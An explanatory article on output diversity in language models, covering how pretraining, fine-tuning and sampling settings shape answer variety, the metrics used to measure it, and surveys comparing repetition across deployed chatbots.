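# Output diversity in language models and how pretraining shapes it

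## What output diversity means, and how models are trained and sampled

A language model answers a prompt by drawing text at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can bring a different answer each time. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ across many samples from the same prompt. In current chatbots it is often low. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five bare requests such as "Write a story". Of the stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 56% had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Across all four models, a lighthouse appeared in just over half of the stories and a character called Elias in about a quarter. The word "lighthouse" appeared about 3,000 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 5.5 times per million in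 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.

Low output diversity is usually blamed on post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. But post-training starts from a model already shaped by pretraining on a huge text corpus with a particular objective. How much variety pretraining supplies, and how much of it survives post-training, are separate and less settled questions.

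### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and across models

"Diversity" covers several comparisons, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. They measured per-input diversity by scoring each set of 16 separately and averaging the 500 scores. For across-input diversity, they took only the first answer to each input and scored those 500 answers as one pool. A model that always wrote the same story for a given prompt, but a different, well-fitted story for each prompt, would score zero per input and well across inputs. Here, output diversity means per-input diversity. Some well-known work measures across-input diversity instead. Guo, Shang and Clavel chose it in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* because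 they wanted general patterns of language.

Variety across models is distinct from variety within one model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, call sameness within one model intra-model repetition and sameness between models inter-model homogeneity. A model can have no output diversity on a prompt and still answer differently from most other models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a cheese, eight times each. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times, while most models favoured cheddar.

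Low output diversity is different from diversity loss, which is a drop in diversity from one model or training stage to the next. Fifty similar answers from a chatbot show low diversity, but showing a loss also requires samples from the earlier model or stage.

### Why it matters

Someone who asks for a single story loses little if a stranger gets the same one, but sameness is a problem for anyone who wants a range of ideas and for a public that reads many such stories. Requests for stories and ideas make up a large part of chatbot use. Jiang and colleagues sorted some 37,000 real queries to GPT-4 and found that about 26,000 were open-ended, and that 58% of those asked for creative content.

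On contested questions, low output diversity could limit whose views are heard. If several answers are defensible and a model always gives the same one, its users encounter that view as though it were the only one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists such value-laden tasks among those at risk, along with creative ones.

They also point to methods that draw many attempts at a problem and then take a majority vote or keep the best. These methods help only if the attempts differ. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, while a second always repeats the same answer to a problem and is right on 30% of problems. With a single attempt they are equally good. With 16 attempts, the first gets at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁶), while the second is still at 30%.

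More diversity is not always better. The prompt writers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted consistency on factual tasks and variety in creative writing. Variety alone is also easy to produce, since random tokens are as diverse as text can be. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only differences among answers that meet a quality threshold.

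### Next-token prediction, cross-entropy and entropy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model so that real text becomes probable. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that really came next:

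$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

In a simplified example, only the tokens "lighthouse", "village" and "station" can follow the words "The story is set in a". If the text continues with "lighthouse" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.7, the loss at this step is 0.36 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms produce). If the model had given it a probability of 0.1, the loss would be 2.30 nats.

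Suppose the corpus contains this phrase 100 times, followed by "lighthouse" 70 times, "village" 20 times and "station" 10 times. The predicted probabilities with the lowest average loss are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Assigning all the probability to "lighthouse" would make the loss infinite on the other 30 passages. Cross-entropy therefore favours matching the spread of the data over picking a single best answer. Izzo (2026) states the general result in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*: a model free to represent any function would minimize the loss by reproducing, for each context, how often each token follows it in the training data.

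Real models only partly match the distribution of their training corpus. Izzo compared models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters with exact counts from their training corpus. On a sample balanced by length and frequency, the match was almost perfect for about 20% of contexts, but the rest included a long tail of large mismatches. The models had particular trouble with frequent contexts that have many plausible continuations. Outputs have the most room to vary in these contexts, so a base model may be less varied than its corpus.

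Entropy puts a number on the spread of a distribution:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For the three settings it is 0.80 nats, and it would reach its maximum of 1.10 if all three were equally likely. Entropy at single tokens differs from variety in whole answers. A model may spread its probability over many wordings of each sentence and still set every story in a lighthouse. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore measures the two separately, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

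### KL divergence has a direction

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence averages over outcomes drawn from $p$, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. If the data splits evenly between two settings, (0.5, 0.5), and the model assigns them probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the data-to-model KL, with the data as $p$, is about 0.51 nats. The model-to-data KL is about 0.37 nats.

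The gap widens as the model gives the second setting less probability. At (0.99, 0.01), the data-to-model KL is 1.61 and the model-to-data KL is 0.64. If the model drops the second setting altogether, the data-to-model KL becomes infinite, because half of the data is now impossible under the model. The model-to-data KL rises only to 0.69, because it averages over what the model produces and so includes no penalty for leaving out villages.

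Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the data-to-model KL divergence. Training cannot change the data's entropy, so minimizing cross-entropy means minimizing this KL divergence, which penalizes the model more than the reverse KL does for giving too little probability to outcomes that occur in the data. In principle, this favors variety at the pretraining stage.

### The training stages in order

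Few developers document every stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for the institute's models of the same name. The table follows the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before it answers. The post-training counts come from Karouzos and colleagues.

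| Stage | Training material | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled text | Lowers next-token cross-entropy |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge | The same |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, including long documents | The same |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.3 million example answers with reasoning | Lowers cross-entropy on the example answers |
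| Preference tuning (DPO) | About 200,000 pairs of answers | Makes the preferred answer of each pair more likely |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | About 105,000 prompts | Makes the model's own well-scored answers more likely |

The stages in the first three rows produce the base model, and the boundaries between them are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and uses the term for any intermediate phase whose data is more specialized than the pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's mid-training data already includes instructions and reasoning traces, so even a "base" model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

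The training objective stays the same until preference tuning or RL. Mid-training keeps next-token prediction, as *ReMiT* (2026) states, and *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as the same maximum-likelihood problem on different data. So if diversity falls during supervised fine-tuning, the example answers are a more plausible cause than the form of the loss. Preference tuning and RL use comparisons or scores, and the goal is no longer to match the spread of a corpus.

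Many RL recipes add a penalty to keep the model close to where it started. Kirk and colleagues multiplied the KL divergence from the model being trained to its fine-tuned starting point by 0.05 and subtracted the result from the reward. This is the lenient direction from the example above, in which dropping half of the starting point's answers produces a divergence of at most 0.69 nats. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3's RL stage has no KL penalty.

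### Temperature and top-p

After training, the model still outputs only probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next distribution. Two settings commonly change the distribution before each pick.

Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

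At temperature 1 nothing changes. For the three story settings the effect is as follows.

| Temperature | Lighthouse | Village | Station | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

Temperature never changes how the tokens rank, and "lighthouse" is still the most probable at temperature 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so software usually takes the most probable token instead, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Some services ignore the setting. In Parikh's test, 47 of 105 models showed no less variation at a requested temperature of 0 than at 1.

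A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given position, and a high temperature makes those more likely too. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, removes them. It keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With $p$ at 0.9, "lighthouse" and "village" remain, at 0.78 and 0.22, and "station" is removed. If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, "lighthouse" passes the threshold alone, so sampling always picks it.

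Studies use different sampling settings, which makes their raw numbers hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1 with top-p of 0.9, and Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 with top-p of 0.95. Under those choices, the same three-setting model would produce lighthouses 70%, 78% and 89% of the time, respectively.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

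The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. "Mode collapse" commonly means that a model's answers cluster around one or a few modes. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* ties the term to what models lose in post-training, while other writers apply it to any narrow output, whatever the cause. "Collapse" also overstates most cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the river dominated model-written metaphors about time, but that a long tail of rarer images also appeared. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, describe a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems, with large vocabularies but heavy reliance on a few stock words and rhymes.

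Model collapse is a loss of diversity over generations of models, in which each new model trains on text that earlier models wrote and rare kinds of text gradually disappear. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments of this sort in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied from one round to the next. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a single first-generation model. Even specialists mix the terms up. The research group EleutherAI lists the fine-tuning paper mentioned above as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while its other title has "Mode" instead of "Model". The two problems can worsen each other, since stories about Elias that people post online may end up in the next pretraining corpus.

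## How diversity is measured across samples

To measure output diversity, researchers sample a model several times on one prompt, compute a score from the set of answers, and average the scores over many prompts. The measures differ mainly in whether they compare the answers' wording, meaning or results. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) use a scheme with roots in ecology and economics to separate three properties that a score can reflect. Variety is how many kinds of item there are, balance is how evenly the items are spread over the kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. None of the 21 measures they tested responded to only one of these properties.

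### Sorting answers into kinds

Diversity is simplest to measure when the answers already have labels. Suppose seven of ten stories are labeled "lighthouse", two "village" and one "station". The number of distinct answers is 3. Entropy over the labels also accounts for how common each one is, and here it is 0.80 nats. Researchers call it semantic entropy when the labels stand for meanings.

Ecologists raise $e$ to the entropy to get an "effective number" of species, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) explain in *The Vendi Score*. The entropy here is 0.80, and $e^{0.80}$ is 2.2, so the ten stories are about as varied as a set spread evenly over 2.2 settings. Another measure is the probability that two independent draws from this distribution agree, which is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%.

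| Split of ten answers | Distinct answers | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Chance that two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 54% |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 34% |

Even with perfect labels, the measures can disagree about which set is more varied. The 7–2–1 split is more varied than the 5–5 split by count and by entropy, but less varied by the chance of agreement, because squaring the shares gives rare answers almost no weight. Ecologists use a family of effective numbers, called Hill numbers, that lets them adjust how much rare kinds count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adapts the whole family for machine learning. A writer who wants one unusual idea may care about the count, while the chance of agreement is closer to what matters for a public that reads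 a model's stories one at a time.

Small samples can miss rare answers. If a model gives three answers with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, ten samples will miss the least likely one 35% of the time. Measured diversity also depends on which labels someone chooses. The same ten stories could split quite differently by plot than by the main character's name.

### Overlap in wording

Distinct-n measures diversity without labels by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. It divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice.

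The ratio falls as texts get longer, since any long English text has to reuse "the". Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace the problem back to research on children's speech, where the score dropped simply because a child talked more. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides by the number of different tokens that $C$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would produce on average:

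$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Liu and colleagues compared both scores with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. EAD had the higher rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.62 versus 0.42 on one dataset and 0.65 versus 0.62 on the other. They also found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter text, so *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in describing it as independent of length.

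The correction also removes little of the length bias when the set is a handful of answers to one prompt. Sixteen answers of 100 tokens each contain 1,600 tokens. Drawing that many at random from the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used would give about 1,559 different tokens, so EAD on single tokens is less than 3% higher than the plain ratio.

Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's short n-grams also occur in reference texts, and self-BLEU uses the model's other answers as the references:

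$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

High scores mean low diversity, so some papers report one minus the score. Paraphrasing the same idea can easily make a set of outputs appear more diverse. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set mostly restated a single idea, while the other included the couple leaving the dog at home. The repetitive set was rated more diverse, at 0.593 against 0.486 when measured as one minus the score.

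Unlike the previous two scores, the linguistic diversity benchmark of Guo and colleagues measures grammar as well as words and meaning. For words, they calculate the share of unique n-grams for lengths one, two and three, then average the three shares. They always use 40,000 randomly chosen n-grams so that output length doesn't affect the score. For grammar, a parser turns each sentence into a tree of dependencies between words, and the score is the average distance between trees. For meaning, they use the average distance between sentence embeddings. They test five tasks, from continuing Wikipedia text to writing stories, with 10,000 inputs per task. They measure diversity across outputs for different inputs and leave repeated samples from one prompt for later work, though the same formulas would apply.

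### Distance in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The most common semantic measure is the mean distance over all pairs of answers:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $d$ is usually the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Tevet and Berant (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that any similarity score for two sentences can be turned into a diversity measure this way. In the 7–2–1 example, if the distance between two stories is 0 when they share a setting and 1 when they don't, then 23 of the 45 pairs differ and $D$ is 0.51.

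A mean over pairs flattens out as variety grows. For two, four and eight equally common and wholly unrelated kinds of answer, its long-run value is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi Score to double each time instead. It starts from a table $\mathbf{K}$ of similarities between all $n$ answers, where 1 means identical. Dividing the table by $n$ and taking its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, much like the shares of the different kinds of answer. The score is the effective number for those shares:

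$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

With all-or-nothing similarity, the eigenvalues for the ten stories are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and seven zeros, so the Vendi Score is again 2.2. If any two different settings count as half alike, the score drops to 1.9. The score accounts for disparity without any labels, but its accuracy depends on the similarity function. An embedding that places all sea stories close together will give even a varied set of them a low score.

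Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They built datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known differences in variety, balance and disparity, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Graph Entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, though its results depended on the embedding model. It was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong only on balance with a third.

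That advice may not apply to sets of ten or sixteen answers to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that, on sets of four sentences, mean embedding similarity's rate of agreement with an AI annotator was within four percentage points of the best Vendi variant's.

An embedding may place "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars" close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Contradiction scores address this weakness with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions between pairs of answers raise the diversity score, and entailments lower it. On the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. They caution that the score cannot distinguish a real range of positions from incoherence. The score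 is also of little use for comparing two unrelated stories, which neither contradict nor imply each other.

### Answers that a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (2025) brings the judgment closer to a user's needs. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other. People applied this test to 1,100 pairs of answers, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), and 1,000 of those pairs served to train a classifier. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups, and the score is the number of groups:

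$$\mathrm{distinct}_k=|\{c_i : i\in[k]\}|$$

Here $c_i$ is the group that answer $i$ belongs to. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes the standard set-up, which draws ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 for 100 hand-picked prompts and 1,000 prompts from real chats.

The count ignores both quality and balance, so NoveltyBench adds a utility score. It models a user who reads the answers in order and goes on to the next with probability $p=0.8$. An answer earns its quality rating $u_i$, on a scale from 1 to 10, only if it opens a new group:

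$$\mathrm{utility}_k=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}u_i\,p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $F$ is the set of positions at which a new group first appears. Suppose all ten stories rate 6, and the three settings first appear in positions 1, 3 and 7. The utility is 2.6, compared with 6 for ten different settings. If the settings first appear in positions 1, 2 and 3, the same ten stories score 3.3. The score therefore depends on the random order of the stories, and this effect averages out only over many prompts. The quality ratings come from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so if it rates only a narrow range of answers highly, that bias affects the score too.

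### Pass@k

For problems with checkable answers, pass@k gives the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing just $k$ answers per problem makes for a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* therefore uses a larger number of samples, $n$, counts the correct ones, $c$, and works out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) also shows that this estimate is unbiased:

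$$\mathrm{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimated chance of getting at least one correct answer is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Plugging the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ is simpler and gives 0.67, but this method's estimates are too low on average. The chance of five failures rises faster and faster as the success rate falls, so underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

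The formula is unbiased, so scores from different values of $n$ are comparable, though a smaller $n$ makes them noisier. *PythonSaga* (2024), for example, cites an evaluation that took 200 samples from open models but only 20 from models behind a paid interface.

Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, since a model that always writes the same correct program scores 1 at every $k$. The growth from pass@1 to pass@16 is more informative because it depends on attempts that differ. But it reflects only differences in correctness, so sixteen copies of a correct proof count the same as sixteen different correct proofs.

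### When each prompt has only one human continuation

A model's diversity is hard to compare with that of its training text. Most passages in a corpus have only one continuation, so nobody can compute the variety of human continuations for each prompt. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy on human text, is the older way to compare the two. Tevet and Berant explain that it is a poor measure of diversity because a model that can only reply "I don't know" scores badly, but so does a highly diverse model that picks tokens at random. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the sampling settings.

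Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, pool many pairs of a prefix $X$ and its continuation $Y$. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains for someone who knows the prefix:

$$H(Y\mid X)=H(X,Y)-H(X)$$

Suppose two prefixes each appear 50 times in a corpus, and each leads to "lighthouse" half the time and "village" the other half. The four prefix-continuation pairs have an entropy of 1.39 nats, and the two prefixes have an entropy of 0.69. The difference, 0.69, is the conditional entropy, which corresponds to an effective two continuations per prefix. A model that always continues the first prefix with "lighthouse" and the second with "village" has a conditional entropy of zero, or one continuation per prefix. Its pooled continuations are still half "lighthouse" and half "village", so distinct-n on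 the continuations would be the same as for the corpus.

Prefixes in real text seldom repeat exactly, so Wu and Farnia use similarity, as in the Vendi Score. They multiply the similarity of two prefixes by the similarity of their continuations, then subtract the entropy of the table of prefix similarities from the entropy of the table of these products. The method relies on prefixes that resemble one another, because if all $n$ prefixes were wholly unrelated, both entropies would equal $\ln n$ and the result would be zero, however varied the text. Wu and Farnia use prefixes of three to five tokens and continuations of two to four, which makes resemblance likely but limits the test to short phrases. A difference between corpus and model is meaningful only if both are measured with the same prefixes, similarity function and number of prefix-continuation pairs.

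### Why quality belongs in the measurement

Errors can raise diversity scores. Suppose one model answers a mathematics question correctly ten times out of ten, while a second gets it right six times and gives four different wrong numbers. The second model has five distinct answers and an effective number of 3.4, while the first scores 1 on both measures. Measures based on embeddings have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for sentences that made no sense, the diversity score based on mean embedding similarity rose from 27 to 42 out of 100.

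The quality threshold that Shypula and colleagues use is meant to prevent this. If $V$ marks an answer as valid and $S$ gives its meaning, their effective semantic diversity for $K$ samples is

$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{\big|\{S(y_k): V(y_k)=1\}\big|}{K}$$

One study measures diversity mainly on programs, because a computer can check both whether they are valid and whether they differ in meaning. Each model writes 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without error and returns a result, and two programs have the same meaning if all their outputs match. If 20 of the 32 programs are valid and those 20 behave in 8 different ways, the score is 8/32, or 0.25.

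Stories can't be checked this way, so an AI judge rates the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. Each pair contributes to the score the product of three numbers: the quality of the first story, the quality of the second, and the difference between them. The scores below are out of 100 and are for models with 8 billion parameters that received no examples in the prompt. The Tülu 3 models start from the Llama 3.1 base model.

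| Model | Story quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Diversity, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The base model ranks first for diversity when quality is ignored and third when quality is counted. Across all the models and prompts that Shypula and colleagues tested, preference-tuned models had higher quality-weighted diversity than base models and models with SFT alone, but this does not hold for every model, as the table shows.

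When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. They scored higher on the main measure because they wrote so many more valid programs. The same samples can therefore show that preference tuning raises diversity or lowers it, depending on whether the score is divided by all the answers or only by the valid ones. Dividing by all the answers is more useful to someone who wants as many usable programs as possible from 32 attempts. Dividing by the valid ones is better for judging whether training has narrowed the range of good answers.

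Karouzos and colleagues calculate mean embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over correct answers only, and treat the difference as variety caused by errors. The second calculation requires a model to give at least two correct answers to a problem, so a weak model's score is based on the easier problems, where there may be less room for answers to differ.

### Checks against human judgment

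Tevet and Berant tested automatic diversity measures in two ways. First, they varied the temperature of language models and checked how well each measure correlated with it. Distinct-n correlated best, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.91 over three tasks, higher than those of the human ratings. For the second test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, each with different content, then rephrased one of their own responses five times. A good measure should score the two kinds of set differently.

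| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human raters | 95% | 81% | 89% |

The percentages are each measure's accuracy at its best possible cut-off, and guessing would give 50%. People did best on all three tasks, and embeddings came much closer to them than word counts did. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording, which people rightly gave less weight. In pilot tests, however, raters gave poorly written sets lower diversity scores and struggled to rate more than ten responses at a time.

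Later checks have relied more on AI annotators. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the diversity of sets of sentences and tested 12 measures against its ratings. On one benchmark, with sentences from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o about 48% of the time, no better than chance, while the best embedding measure reached 81%. On another benchmark, word-overlap and embedding measures did about equally well. GPT-4o agreed with five trained annotators 80.6% of the time, but this comparison covered only 70 pairs of sets, all of them well written. Self-BLEU did worst on nonsensical and scrambled sentences, where GPT-4o's ratings were not checked against human ones. The preference for embeddings over word overlap is well supported for ordinary prose, though the size of the advantage depends on the task.

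### What makes studies hard to compare

The number of samples alone can change a diversity score. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average number of distinct answers is 2.4 in 8 samples and 2.8 in 16. Dividing that number by the number of samples, as the main formula of Shypula and colleagues does, makes the score fall from 0.30 to 0.17. Mean pairwise distance stays the same on average, so Shypula and colleagues switch to it when sets differ in size. The number of samples can vary even between papers that use the same benchmark. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports NoveltyBench scores from 8 samples rather than the usual 10, which lowers the highest possible count.

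Temperature matters at least as much. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the three-setting model's effective number from 2.2 to 1.4 without any change in training. Using one temperature for every model does not fully solve this problem. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, but the recommended setting for their base model is 1, so its outputs were probably less varied than they would be in normal use.

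Answer length directly affects measures based on word counts. Its effect on embedding measures is less clear, because Su and colleagues tested only single sentences. For models that reason before answering, researchers must also decide whether to count the reasoning as part of the answer. Karouzos and colleagues remove it before measuring diversity, so two responses that reach the same final text through different reasoning count as identical.

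Su and colleagues found that the choice of embedding model can change the ranking of measures. An embedding trained on style will also miss differences in meaning. AI judges have their own biases. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second set 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. So they had it score each set separately and averaged five ratings.

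## Surveys of deployed chatbots

Much of the evidence on output diversity comes from surveys of finished models, in which researchers send many models the same prompts and compare the answers. Researchers largely agree that individual models repeat themselves. They disagree more about whether models from different companies give the same answers and whether newer models are more varied than older ones.

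### How much a single model repeats itself

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended queries from real chats to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8.

*NoveltyBench* counts the answers that a user would find different, which is easier to interpret than a similarity of 0.8. Among 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 different answers in ten tries and GPT-4o averaged 2.9. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023, all five answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight members of the research team named eight different cars.

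*NoveltyBench* acknowledges, though, that the team's answers come from eight people, and that any one of them would probably name the same car every time. In that respect, a model that repeats itself is similar to one person who answers consistently.

Larger models in the same family were often less varied:

| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
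| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Some of the smallest Llama's variety seems to come from poor answers, judging by its utility score, which also counts quality. This is less of a concern for the smallest Gemma, which had the highest utility of all 20 models. The size trend has exceptions. The largest Llama was more varied than the 70-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. The classifier that sorts the answers agreed with human labels on only 79% of test pairs, so small gaps between models may not be meaningful.

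Parikh's census of one-word answers covers much newer models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Between July and early October 2026, Parikh asked each model to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and ran each prompt eight times. Claude Fable 5 gave an average of only 1.6 different answers per prompt. Repetition varied widely even within one company's models. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor v3.2 did so in only 7.

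### Sameness between different companies' models

Jiang and colleagues found that different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to a query from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all come from one if every model had its own distinct style and ideas.

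Schaeffer and colleagues object that these results lack a good baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* contrasts its high similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated queries, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the original data to compare answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same query, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

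Some of the effect remains even against this stricter baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of same-query pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for different ideas. The figure of eight models is ambiguous, because Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight is far from complete mixing. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the objection by describing the unrelated pairs as a reference for scale and "not a matched baseline".

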